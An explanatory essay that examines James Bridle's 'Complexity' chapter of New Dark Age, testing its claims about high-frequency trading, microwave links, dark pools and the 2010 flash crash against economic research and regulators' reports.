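# James Bridle on high-frequency trading, warehouses and automated complexity

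## The chapter and its argument

"Complexity" is the fifth of ten chapters in *New Dark Age* (2018), a book about technology and knowledge by the British artist and writer James Bridle. The chapter mainly covers high-frequency trading (in which computer programs profit by reacting to prices faster than others, in thousandths or millionths of a second), Amazon's warehouses and the ride-hailing app Uber, then turns to online shops, household gadgets and malicious software. Bridle argues that no one can any longer see such automated systems whole, that a few people profit from this, and that the way the systems fail shows how society at large now works.

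Bridle was born in 1980 and comes from London. According to Prospect's profile *James Bridle* (2022), they use they/them pronouns and had by then lived on a Greek island for seven years. They studied computer science and cognitive science at University College London and coined the term "New Aesthetic" for the ways the digital world appears in the physical one. Much of their art tests machines in physical places. In 2017 they built a self-driving car, took it up Mount Parnassus and poured a ring of salt around it in the pattern of a "do not cross" road marking. The car jerked back and forth but never got out, as the editor Leo Hollis recounts in *New Dark Age*, a letter to Verso's readers.

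The book argues against the belief that quantitative data can supply a coherent model of the world, and with it a reliable way to act. "Complexity" comes between chapters on big data and machine learning, and is the chapter most concerned with money and work.

### The Nor

The chapter grew out of "The Nor", an art project that the Hayward Gallery in London commissioned for its exhibition MIRRORCITY, which ran from 14 October 2014 to 4 January 2015. Bridle (2014) described the subject on the project page, *The Nor*, as "lines of power inscribed on the city". The theme was paranoia. Feeling watched is a classic symptom of paranoia, but people in a city full of cameras really are being watched.

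Bridle made three journeys and published an essay on each. On the first, they walked around central London for two days, photographing more than a thousand surveillance cameras, and were put under citizen's arrest and given a police caution. On the second, they traced the radio beacons that guide aircraft, many of which are on old airfields or behind fences in the woods. On the third, they cycled from Slough to Basildon along the microwave links that carry trading data. The ride was about sixty miles according to the book and "nearly a hundred" according to *The Nor* (2014), Bridle's blog post from the time, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

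Bridle calls this psychogeography, a term from the French situationist Guy Debord, who in 1955 defined it as the study of how surroundings affect people's emotions and behaviour. Debord thought that the things people meet in a commercial society stand in for a deeper reality they cannot see, and that people who lose touch with that reality lose some of their power to act. Walking the city attentively was a way to regain it. Bridle applies the idea to networks. A passer-by cannot see a trading program, but the program needs a building, a mast and a landlord, and these leave records such as planning applications and site licences. The White Review's *James Bridle's 'New Dark Age'* makes the political point that these networks only look invisible because somebody has made them look that way.

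The method has a limit that affects everything after it. A visitor to a building can learn where a system is, who pays for it and who lives next door, but not what the programs inside do, still less how they affect one another.

### Five premises

Bridle argues by piling up cases and never numbers the steps. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. Companies arrange automated systems for the efficiency of machines, not for human understanding. In an Amazon warehouse books sit next to saucepans, and only the computer knows where anything is. For people, Bridle writes, the arrangement is "completely incomprehensible".
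2. This hides the systems from most of the people they affect and enriches the few who can see in. Markets became opaque to newcomers and "radically visible to those in the know".
3. When many such systems interact at speed, "nobody at all sees what's actually going on".
4. The failures that result are ordinary events, and society at large now shows the same pattern.
5. Complexity is therefore "not a condition to be tamed, but a lesson to be learned".

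Premise 4 contains two claims of very different strength. The first is that failures of this kind are common. Bridle moves from market crashes to a smart lock that let a stranger into a reviewer's home, and to fridges from which hackers could read their owners' email passwords, and calls these cases merely the most eye-catching examples of something that happens every day. This could be checked by counting cases, but Bridle only gives selected examples. The second claim is an analogy, and it is the weakest step in the argument. Bridle suggests that the wider world's equivalent of a flash crash (a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes) might look like what people are already living through: rising inequality, mass surveillance, the growth of the far right and the ruin of the natural environment. Bridle concedes that none of these comes directly from new technology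 and blames a general inability to perceive the networked effects of what people and companies do. Bridle offers no mechanism for this and no way to distinguish it from the many other explanations of, say, inequality.

Two of the examples in this part are also wrong on an important point, the origin of the software. Bridle writes that nobody knows for certain who developed Mirai, which took over cameras and video recorders in 2016 and knocked out large parts of the internet. Three men had pleaded guilty to creating it in a US federal court in December 2017, six months before the book came out. Bridle says much the same of Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, although press investigations had traced it to the United States and Israel by 2012. Siemens made the control equipment there, not the centrifuges. Mirai still shows how easily someone can turn badly secured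 devices into a weapon, but neither example supports the suggestion that such software emerges without an author.

Bridle puts the last premise more plainly in Google Design's *DesignNotes Transcript E17*, an interview from a 2018 conference in Helsinki. Bridle says that most design hides complexity so that people don't have to think, and that the task is to think about it without being overwhelmed, "not to try and solve it", and not to panic. This advice describes an attitude, and the closest the book comes to a practice is what Bridle calls systemic literacy. Mari Bastashevski (2019), in *James Bridle's New Dark Age*, a review for Burlington Contemporary, explains it as understanding the reasons behind a system's design and being able to explore and change its settings.

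### Hidden from outsiders, hidden from everyone

Midway through the chapter, Bridle lists the losers, among them emissions testers, Amazon's staff, Uber's drivers and people on polluted streets, and says that they never see the market, but then adds that nobody does. These are separate claims. A system may be hidden from the people it affects while its operators can see into it, or even its operators may be unable to follow its behaviour as a whole.

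Volkswagen's diesel cars, one of Bridle's own cases, contained software that was hidden from drivers and regulators but understood by the people who put it there. The software detected an emissions test from signs such as the speed, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, and switched the engine to a cleaner mode until the test was over. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to forty times the American limit.

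Proving a case of that sort takes documents, measurements or an inside witness. The same evidence tends to count against the larger claim that the system is hidden from everyone, because an insider who can explain the system shows that somebody understood it. Better evidence for that claim would be a case where investigators have full records and cooperative operators but still cannot work out what happened. In a middle case, which may be the most common, nobody can follow events as they happen, but somebody can reconstruct them months later.

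The two claims can both be true, since they apply at different scales. A trading firm may know its own programs well, and profit from that knowledge, while having little idea what everyone else's programs will do next. Some of Bridle's examples fit neither claim. Amazon once carried T-shirts with slogans urging violence against women. A simple program had assembled the slogans from a list of some 700 verbs and matching pronouns. Anyone who looked would have understood the mechanism at once, but it seems that for a long time nobody did.

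That example also shows how little of the chapter concerns artificial intelligence in the current sense. Bridle describes trading programs as following "fixed – but highly complex – strategies", and the defeat software in the Volkswagens followed rules that someone had written down. Exceptions include a company that ran film scripts through neural networks to predict their takings. Machine learning, where a program forms its own rules from examples, belongs to the following chapter of *New Dark Age*, "Cognition", as does the claim that such systems are ultimately inscrutable. That chapter opens with the story of an army network that was supposed to spot tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. (Bridle calls the story probably apocryphal; Hollis's letter retells it as fact.) A person with access could therefore read most of the programs in "Complexity" line by line. If nobody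 sees the whole, the reason must be secrecy, speed, the number of programs and their interaction, and the evidence must concern those factors.

A system hidden in either of these ways can still be overseen, meaning that some person or body can watch it, understand enough of it, and stop or correct it. American regulators exposed Volkswagen in 2015 although the company had built the software to deceive them. An exchange can halt trading after a steep fall without knowing which program began it. Bastashevski similarly observes in Burlington Contemporary that people may no longer understand how high-frequency trading works, but they can still examine and change the conditions under which automated journalism influences automated markets. Bridle's premises, even if all true, would show that complete understanding is out of reach, but control seldom requires it.

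### Accelerationism and the Greek myths

Near the end of the chapter, Bridle disagrees with people who share most of Bridle's politics. Accelerationists hold that society should speed up the technological processes that seem to be damaging it, either to take control of them for better purposes or to bring down the existing order. Left-wing accelerationists look forward to robots doing all the work while everyone enjoys the proceeds, and they would pursue this through the traditional means of nationalisation, taxation and class politics.

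Bridle's first objection is that complexity itself drives inequality, because only a few people can understand and control the machinery, whoever owns it. The second is that the logic behind the technology may be "tainted at the source", since it means looking for one correct answer to every problem and putting efficiency above all other aims.

The dispute is over whether the harm comes from the arrangement or from the owner. A publicly owned warehouse could keep its computer-arranged shelves and drop the penalties for slow work. Nothing Bridle says rules this out, and a left accelerationist could fairly cite the warehouse in support of their own position. The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because nationalising a trading firm would not teach the public to read its code. Even so, Bridle dismisses the whole position in two paragraphs, and Bastashevski was right to want more.

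The chapter closes with the myth of Epimetheus, who gave each animal its special quality but forgot to keep one for humans. His brother Prometheus made up for this by stealing fire and craft from the gods. Humans, now powerful, began fighting, so the gods sent Hermes with two more gifts, respect for others and a sense of justice, to be shared equally by everyone.

Bridle uses Epimetheus, Prometheus and Hermes to represent three attitudes to technology. Epimetheus stands for hindsight and is "the god of big data", which draws only on the past and repeats its omissions. Prometheus stands for foresight without wisdom, as in the rush into extraction, server farms and on-demand delivery. Hermes, the god of language and interpretation, stands for accepting that there can be several, contested answers. On this reading, a crash shows that the world did not fit the model, and Bridle thinks people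 see most clearly at such moments.

Hermes changes roles in the chapter. In the myth he brings justice, a political remedy that lets people live together with dangerous tools, but in the closing pages he brings ambiguity. His role in the myth would suit an argument for laws, regulators and unions, and Bridle does say that progress needs tempering with social justice. The final line about complexity as a lesson, however, fits his later role.

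### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers of *New Dark Age* mostly admired its examples but doubted its theory. Kirkus Reviews found "nightmarish prophecies" in the book and compared Bridle to an Orwell of the computer age. ArtReview's *Rage Against the Systems* called it a "startling call to arms" that favours literacy over breaking machines, but found its attempt to build a unifying theory from scattered insights the least convincing part. The White Review thought informed readers would find no revelation in the book, but valued it for showing how finance, entertainment and climate are connected.

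Rhizome's *Entering the Gray Zone* made the sharpest criticism, that Bridle's prophecies come without a clear plan of action. Its example from this chapter was that Bridle never considers a tax on financial transactions, which would hobble trading that depends on tiny margins. Whatever the merits of such a tax, the example is well chosen, because a government could levy it on every trade without understanding any of the trading strategies. Rhizome concluded that Bridle overstates the power of the network and underestimates collective action.

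### The 2023 edition and later statements

Verso reissued the book on 14 March 2023, according to Penguin Random House's *New Dark Age* page, and Verso's *New Dark Age* page describes the paperback as "fully updated and revised". The new material that readers describe is outside "Complexity". Hollis mentions image generators such as DALL-E and the mass appropriation of pictures behind them, the relation between AI and colonialism, and efforts to preserve disappearing languages. Henry Powell, in *James Bridle, 'New Dark Age'*, places the discussion of image generators in an updated afterword, and the lines he quotes from "Complexity" match the 2018 text almost word for word. Powell also wonders how anyone could be complicit in these systems and keep a critical distance from them.

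Bridle has returned to the chapter's themes several times since. In *The Conspiracy of the Algorithm* (Jacobin, 2023), an essay on the sense of losing control, Bridle retells a story from the book about an IBM computer that stood behind a shop window in Manhattan in 1948. Crowds watched it for weeks without knowing that it was simulating hydrogen bombs.

The most direct restatement is Bridle's *AI is doing exactly what its creators want it to do* (2024), an interview with the Spanish newspaper El Mundo. Asked what people can do in a world too complex to understand, Bridle denied ever having meant that people were blind. Bridle said that taking a thing apart to master it does not work on a financial market or the climate, because people live inside such systems and shape them. The question then becomes how to live justly within them, which is an ethical one. This answer gives premise 5 more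 content than it had in 2018.

Elsewhere in the same interview, Bridle denies that AI has escaped its creators' control and says it does what they want, "which is make money". Bridle accuses the few people who control the big technology companies of pretending to have no power, as if they too were at the mercy of systems that, in Bridle's view, everyone creates together. This accusation is in tension with the claim that "nobody at all sees what's actually going on", which those people could use to support their pretence. Bridle also says that technology in itself is not the problem and that any technological problem is political at sufficient scale. These views put Bridle closer to the left accelerationists than the chapter suggested.

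Power remains the main theme of Bridle's later work. In *Interview with James Bridle*, for the Brussels arts centre Bozar, Bridle told Vermeulen that the threat lies in how companies are using AI, which strengthens an ever-smaller number of people. In *Actually Existing Solarpunk* (2025), they explain that they say "actually existing AI" to separate the reality from the hype. Le Random's podcast *James Bridle* (April 2026) lists the consolidation of power and environmental destruction among the effects they see AI having now. Bridle's answer to the helplessness that opaque systems produce has also become practical. They told Vermeulen that building their own solar panels had made them feel less uncertain, and that they were trying to start a community energy scheme.

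## High-frequency trading and the buildings it runs in

Bridle explains high-frequency trading through two pressures, latency and visibility. Latency is the time a message takes to travel between two points, such as two exchanges. Visibility, which traders have to pay for, is the ability to see what is happening in a market quickly enough to act on it. Both became important when exchanges replaced their trading floors with computers. Trades now take place inside a matching engine, the computer an exchange uses to pair buy and sell orders, so the distance to that computer matters.

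### How speed earns money

The same share often trades in several places at once, and assets whose prices move together often trade in different places. Suppose a fund that tracks an index of America's 500 largest companies is on offer in New Jersey at $200.00. Futures on that index, which are contracts that pay out according to where the index goes, trade near Chicago. A large buyer pushes the futures up, and the fund is now worth $200.05. For a few thousandths of a second, the New Jersey matching engine still holds offers to sell at $200.00, because news of the change hasn't reached the traders who posted them. The program whose order arrives first buys at the old price and can soon sell at the new one.

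Traders call an offer left at an outdated price a stale quote. Whoever posted it races to cancel it, and a trader who cancels too late loses what a faster program gains by trading against it. The matching engine handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so even if ten firms learn of a price move at the same time, only the firm whose message arrives first wins.

Market making is a second way to make money from speed. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described it in the London Review of Books in 2014, after four years of talking to high-frequency traders. A market-making program constantly offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. It needs speed mostly for defence, to withdraw outdated quotes before a rival trades against them. Bridle's chapter covers predatory traders at length but hardly mentions market makers, although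 one firm may be both.

### Chicago to New Jersey

Bridle's main example is a cable that the company Spread Networks laid in 2009–10, at a cost of $300 million, from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange to Nasdaq's data centre in Carteret, New Jersey. According to *New Dark Age*, the cable cut the time a message took between the two from seventeen milliseconds to thirteen. These figures must be for round trips, because the distance is about 1,200 km and light travels through glass at about 200,000 km a second, so it needs 6 milliseconds one way and 12 there and back. Radio waves travel through air at about 300,000 km a second and need 4 milliseconds one way and 8 there and back.

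Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, measured the change by using trading records from 558 trading days to match price moves in Chicago futures with the reactions in New Jersey. Before Spread's cable, the fastest route allowed a reaction in 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds. The cable cut this to about 6.65 milliseconds, or 13.3 for the round trip. By those figures, it saved between 1.2 and 2.6 milliseconds per round trip, not four. Bridle's "saving of about $75 million per millisecond" is actually a cost, the $300 million divided by four.

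Microwave links were soon faster than the cable. McKay Brothers opened one in 2012, and Dice's *Microwaves Could Solve Need for Long-Haul, Low-Latency Networks* gives its round trip as 8.27 milliseconds, which fits Bridle's claim that McKay gained about four milliseconds. Since light needs 3.93 milliseconds each way, there was little left to gain on the long stretch, and firms began to compete over the last few hundred metres. MacKenzie (2019), in *Just how fast?*, describes a field beside the Chicago exchange's data centre for which an affiliate of the trading firm Jump paid $14 million, to save perhaps a millionth of a second. Rivals had built seventeen microwave links on the route since 2010, but only three firms were still competing. The fastest programs took five microseconds (millionths of a second) to respond to a signal in 2011 and 84 nanoseconds (billionths) in 2018. By 2023 they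 took 8 nanoseconds, according to a later address by MacKenzie quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, compares the race for speed to a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to buy speed so that faster rivals can't profit at its expense, but once they have all spent the money, none is ahead.

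The value of a millisecond is hard to establish. Bridle quotes a partner of McKay's who put it at up to $100 million a year for a large trading firm. NeXXCom Wireless gave the same figure in Cablefax's *Who's Winning the Race to HFT Zero Latency*, but admitted that nobody could measure the effect accurately. The figure looks like a sales pitch, since both sold fast links and one estimate that Laughlin and his co-authors cite puts the entire industry's 2012 revenue at only $1.8 billion.

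### Visibility and dark pools

An exchange broadcasts every change in its orders, but customers who pay more receive the updates sooner. MacKenzie's contacts told him that the Chicago exchange charged $10,000 a month for its direct feed and that this was cheap. Space for a firm's own computers in the same building as the matching engine could easily cost over $1 million a year. Guo, Li and colleagues note in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) that ordinary Chinese investors typically get a new snapshot of the market every three to six seconds. In one of their examples, a firm with the full data could have seen 22 changes within 50 milliseconds.

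Bridle takes the moral that "the have-nots never saw the market at all" from *Flash Boys* (2014), Michael Lewis's bestseller about high-frequency trading. Lewis's main source, Brad Katsuyama, traded for the Royal Bank of Canada in Manhattan. When Katsuyama tried to accept offers on several exchanges at once, the first order went through and the other offers vanished.

MacKenzie explains this with a map in his London Review of Books article. The bank's orders reached one exchange in Weehawken, just across the river, about two milliseconds before they reached Nasdaq in Carteret. A direct, well-designed cable would have cut that gap to about a tenth of its length. Two milliseconds gave fast programs ample time to see the first trade and change their prices elsewhere. On this reading, *Flash Boys* is as much about banks that took poor care of their clients' orders as about wicked traders. The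 have-not in this story was a large bank, which dealt with the problem once it understood it. MacKenzie suspects that fund managers' fees and needless trading cost pension savers more than high-frequency trading does.

Bridle calls stealth the fast programs' "primary tactic", but big investors rely on it too. A bank with an order for 100,000 Apple shares may split it into as many as a thousand pieces and try to make them look like small investors' orders, because a visible order of that size would drive up the price. Big investors also use dark pools, private trading venues that do not show orders to the public before they are carried out. According to a 2015 US Securities and Exchange Commission report that Bridle cites, dark pools handled a fifth of trades in exchange-listed stocks.

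Clients used these pools partly to escape high-frequency traders, but some operators quietly let the traders in. Bridle reports that Barclays and Credit Suisse paid $154 million in fines in 2016 for doing so. He refers to a single pool, but each bank ran its own. This is a good example of a system hidden from outsiders, since the banks knew who was in their pools but their clients did not.

Bridle adds that nobody can know how much the clients lost. That may be true of any one pension fund, but researchers have estimated part of the total. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) cites a study of British dark pools that put the potential profit from out-of-date prices at about £4.2 million a year. That is small for a whole country, though it covers only one way of losing money.

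### From Slough to Basildon

Bridle followed the microwave dishes by bicycle from a data centre in Slough, west of London, to another in Basildon, to the east. The dishes hung from floodlights at a Tube depot in Upminster, a gym in Dagenham, run-down tower blocks in Barking and a fire station mast. In 2013 the council had approved an application from a company called Decyben SAS to put four on the roof of Hillingdon Hospital.

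According to *New Dark Age*, a 2017 freedom of information request revealed that Decyben was a front for McKay Brothers. The London Stock Exchange and a company called Vigilant also held licences for the site. Bridle calls Vigilant a Canadian bandwidth supplier, but the anthropologist Laumonier's *HFT in my backyard* lists it as the network of DRW, a Chicago trading firm. The hospital trust refused to disclose its commercial terms, so the rent remains unknown.

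Bridle assumes that the rent came nowhere near the National Health Service's £700 million shortfall for 2017. No hospital roof could have earned that much, so the comparison doesn't show whether the hospital got a fair price. Owners of well-placed sites have sometimes earned high rents. Alex Pilosov, who led the building of the first microwave link from Chicago, told MacKenzie that he had advised the owners of the towers he used to charge his rivals three times his own rent, and that the rivals paid. If Hillingdon's managers didn't know what their roof was worth to traders, the hospital may have lost money through the kind of ignorance Bridle describes, but this can't be checked because of the refusal to publish the rent.

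DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that the London Stock Exchange ran its matching engine in its own data centre in central London. Bridle's chapter incorrectly says that the exchange processed most of its orders in the Slough building, Equinix LD4, which housed its rival BATS Chi-X. Bridle's route went through the City, so they probably came closer to the London Stock Exchange's matching engine there than they had in Slough.

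The mistake obscures why some of the dishes were there. A short cable could have connected the two exchanges if they had been in one building, but they were more than twenty miles apart. A share that traded on both could therefore briefly have two prices, which made a fast link between them worth paying for. The London Stock Exchange sold one itself. A-Team Insight's *London Stock Exchange Taps NeXXCom for Low-Latency Equinix Wireless Service* describes a 24-mile radio link, with eight relay points, from the exchange's City data centre to LD4. This link may be why the exchange had a licence at Hillingdon. Bridle's point about wealth perched on a public hospital still holds despite the mistake.

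These locations have since changed. Euronext, which runs the Paris and Amsterdam exchanges among others, moved its main data centre from Basildon to Bergamo in Italy in June 2022. Its reasons included Brexit and the wish to control its own computers (Euronext, 2022). It could also now earn the money from renting space to traders. According to its *Data Centre migration* page, the London Stock Exchange moved to a new site in London in February 2023.

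### Do fast traders take from everyone else?

The best evidence on the harm comes from Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, economists with ties to the British financial regulator and the University of Chicago. Ordinary market data include only orders that had some effect. A program that goes for a stale quote and arrives too late leaves no trace, so nobody can tell from these data that there was a race. The regulator used its legal powers to obtain all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts, for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when two or more participants went for the same share at the same price at almost the same instant and only some succeeded.

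The study found an average of 537 races a day for each of the hundred largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner was most often ahead by five to ten microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, but the average prize was only about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the taking in races but supplied only 42% of the quotes taken, so on balance they were taking money from slower participants, as Bridle says.

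Spread over all trading outside the races, the cost came to about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households need not worry about this when they plan their savings. The total is substantial for large investors, and the researchers calculate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate the cost across the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year, although they extrapolate from nine weeks in one country. An earlier estimate put the trade between Chicago index futures and the matching fund at $75 million a year for all firms together, which is another reason to doubt that one millisecond could bring one firm $100 million.

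High-frequency trading can harm investors, but fast market makers may also save them money. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*. They had Nasdaq records from 2009 that identified the fast traders in 120 stocks. They trained a machine-learning model to recognise the same patterns in public data and applied it to 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023. Spreads were 28% lower when fast traders' supply of quotes was one standard deviation higher, and 38% higher when their trading against other people's quotes rose by the same measure. The link between fast market-making and lower spreads became stronger during the Covid-19 crisis. They warn against treating the numbers as precise causal effects, since fast traders choose which stocks to trade.

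Guo and colleagues have better evidence of causation, from Shenzhen. When trading opens there, a rush of orders delays the data for some groups of shares more than others, for reasons that have little to do with the shares themselves. Faster data led to more aggressive trading, bigger short-term price swings and greater losses for people whose quotes were out of date. Prices also became slightly more accurate. They attribute the pattern partly to Chinese rules that generally stop investors from reselling shares on the day they buy them, which makes market-making difficult and pushes fast firms towards trading against other people's quotes.

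Bridle is right that some fast traders profit at the expense of slower ones, but wrong to treat this as the whole of high-frequency trading. The harm also depends on rules that regulators and exchanges can change.

Bridle's step from high-frequency trading to inequality in general is harder still to support. Bridle cites the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* against the belief that technical progress will make societies more equal, and reports that the richest 0.1% of Americans own as much as the bottom 90%. Bridle then claims that technology is "a key driver of inequality" and that its opacity is a key factor. The passages from Piketty don't support that. In them he calls it largely illusory to expect technology to favour skill over inherited wealth, but he doesn't say that technology caused the gap. High-frequency trading is also too small to explain much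 of the gap. The $5 billion a year is a worldwide figure, and the firms spend a good part of their revenue on towers, cables and rent.

### What outsiders have found out

Patient outsiders have learned a lot about high-frequency trading, though Bridle presents it as a world hidden from view. MacKenzie learned about it largely by asking people. Laumonier read Belgian planning and radio files, then visited the towers. He also tracked down someone who had attended the 2012 auction at which the Belgian state sold an old American military mast near the coast. Bidding rose from €255,000 to €5 million, and the bewildered auctioneer twice called for a break. Jump bought the mast to send a signal across the Channel. When Laumonier visited it, he found the doors open and an emergency stop button in front of him.

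Laughlin's team worked at a larger scale, reconstructing fifteen networks between Chicago and New Jersey from public licence records. *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) did the same more systematically.

Public bodies have sometimes used such information to reject proposals. In 2016, two microwave companies applied to build masts on the Kent coast, each as tall as the Eiffel Tower. Dover District Council turned them down, and the networks had to keep to a longer route, which adds about ten microseconds.

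It is much harder to find out what the programs are doing. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago exchange's public data feed, notes that the feed omits the failed orders that would reveal a race. In London, a regulator had to use its legal powers to get them. MacKenzie asked which firms detect and exploit the split-up orders of big investors, and concluded that even those who do it may not fully know it, because their programs respond to patterns that tend to make money. This gives some support to Bridle's stronger claim that parts of the market are hidden from everyone.

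### A tax or a slower clock

Judging by the London figures, the transaction tax that Rhizome's reviewer had in mind could be small. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, and races made up about a fifth of that trading, so the winners made roughly two basis points on what they traded in races. A tax of £2 on every £10,000 would take all of that profit. A pension fund that keeps its shares for years would barely notice the charge itself.

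But market makers also earn tiny margins. MacKenzie was told that a tenth of a cent per share is a good result. If a tax drove them out or made them widen their spreads, the pension fund would pay for that as well. Governments can exempt market makers, but the exemption may then cover the racers too, since they are often the same firms. Britain already charges 0.5% on most share purchases, many times more than would be needed, with relief for financial intermediaries. The races that Aquilina and colleagues counted took place under that tax.

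Batch auctions address the race more directly. The matching engine would collect orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price instead of handling them one by one. Arriving five microseconds earlier would almost never matter, and firms that wanted the same stale quote would have to outbid one another for it. Investors would keep the benefits of automated market-making. The estimated 17% saving comes from this kind of reform.

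MacKenzie points out that exchanges would have to stop sending out data between auctions, or the race would move to the last millisecond before each one. He suggests trying the auctions on a few shares first, because changes to a system this complicated can have unexpected effects. Auctions that run alongside ordinary trading may not keep fast traders out. According to a headline on Risk.net's *Latency* page, market impact (how far an order moves the price against the person placing it) jumped eightfold as more trades moved to periodic auctions.

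The larger obstacle is commercial. According to research cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), established exchanges don't adopt batch auctions because they make money from selling speed. A programmer in Chicago, whose firm was spending "godawful amounts of cash" on computers, proposed the same reform to MacKenzie but called it a dream that would never come true because too many people were doing well out of the present arrangement.

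## Flash crashes and the claim that nobody sees the whole

Flash crashes are Bridle's main evidence that nobody sees the whole of an automated market. That claim could mean that nobody can foresee a crash, that nobody can follow it as it happens, that nobody can stop it, or that nobody can explain it afterwards. Bridle doesn't separate these meanings, but whether a particular crash supports the claim depends on which meaning is used.

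### The crash of 6 May 2010

*New Dark Age* describes a flash crash that began while American shares were drifting down over the Greek debt crisis. At 2:42 p.m., the Dow Jones index started a fall of some 600 points in five minutes, and by 3:07 it had regained almost all of them. Bridle attributes the speed to feedback. Many trading programs were set to sell at certain prices, so each fall triggered sales that caused the next. Bridle also reports a theory that fast traders started the crash by flooding the exchanges with orders they never meant to carry out. The chapter makes two errors that don't affect its argument. It dates the crash to 10 May instead of 6 May, and it calls this the biggest single-day fall in the market's history, though the index closed only about 3% down, compared with 23% on 19 October 1987.

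America's securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their final report that September. Their account begins at 2:32, when a fund manager, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract, traded in Chicago, on an index of 500 large companies, and each contract was then worth a little over $50,000. The fund manager used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

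Under that rule, the program's own sales can cause it to sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the program sells 900 in the next. Fast traders buy many of these but don't want to keep them, so they sell them on, often to one another. If this reselling raises volume to 50,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next minute, though no new buyer has come. The regulators found an extreme example in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, when fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

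Real buyers were meanwhile disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, puts the orders waiting to buy at about 100,000 contracts in the morning, 15,000 at 2:40 and 1,000 some four minutes later. Orders close to the current price held steady for most of the afternoon, and the exchange published only ten price steps in either direction, so traders saw little sign on their screens of the decline further down. In the last half-second, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down 12.75 points. Nearly half of that drop came within five milliseconds, from stop orders. These become sales once the price falls to a set level, so the feedback Bridle describes did occur, at least at the end.

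Bridle leaves out that the matching engine paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28. The exchange had set it to do this whenever a cascade of stop orders threatened to move the price more than six points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the engine executed no trades. Trading then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. This rule, written in advance, was enough to stop the crash. Prices steadied and soon began to climb.

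### A penny and $100,000

Shares had no such pause across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but orders went to venues that hadn't. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out a few days later that the futures were already recovering by then. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their prices at the start of that period.

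Regulators explained in 2010 why some trades went through at a penny or $100,000, though Bridle writes that the reasons are "still not fully understood". Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price. Those who didn't want to trade met the requirement with placeholders called stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at a penny or to sell at $100,000. Once the serious orders had gone, an order to sell at any price could be filled at a penny. Bridle is right that orders "never intended to be executed" went through, but wrong to treat them as part of a high-frequency trader's trick. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and the SEC banned stub quotes later that year. Berman added that the evidence supported neither the theory that fast traders caused the crash by flooding the exchanges nor the opposite view that they had steadied prices.

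Berman's interviews are better evidence for Bridle's claim. Traders told the SEC that prices were moving so fast that they suspected faulty data. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and many didn't want to trade if the prices were real. At one point Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23%, and the whole market did not have about $25 million available to buy them. A minute later they were down 36%. Berman concluded that the participants "really didn't know what was happening", and wondered whether only the most sophisticated firms could still manage their own dealings with the market. Bridle's claim therefore holds for most of the people involved, including professionals, in the sense that they could not follow events.

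### Who caused it

CME Group (2010) objected to blaming the fund. The fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading while it was selling, and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of its orders went through while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but these figures pose a problem for the regulators' account.

These figures are less awkward once the contracts that fast traders were just passing around are excluded. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. While the price was falling, sales by investors who were mainly selling exceeded purchases by those who were mainly buying by about 34,000 contracts. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in roughly the same period, which was a small part of the trading but about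 as large as the entire gap between sellers and buyers. The fast traders and market makers could not fill that gap, since together they never held more than about 6,000 contracts.

The study also compared the fast traders' second-by-second behaviour with that of the three days before, and found no significant change in their pattern as prices fell. This supports Bridle's claim better than evidence of programs behaving erratically would, because a firm could have known its own program perfectly, and watched it behave as usual, without seeing a crash coming. The general danger was foreseeable, though. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by two economists, Huang and Wang, in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms market makers and causes a crash without any bad news.

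Another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, emerged five years later. He traded the E-mini from his parents' home near Heathrow and used spoofing, which meant placing large orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would believe many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 and admitted to contributing to the crash, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed". According to the authorities' own court papers, he switched his program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, so he can hardly have been the main cause.

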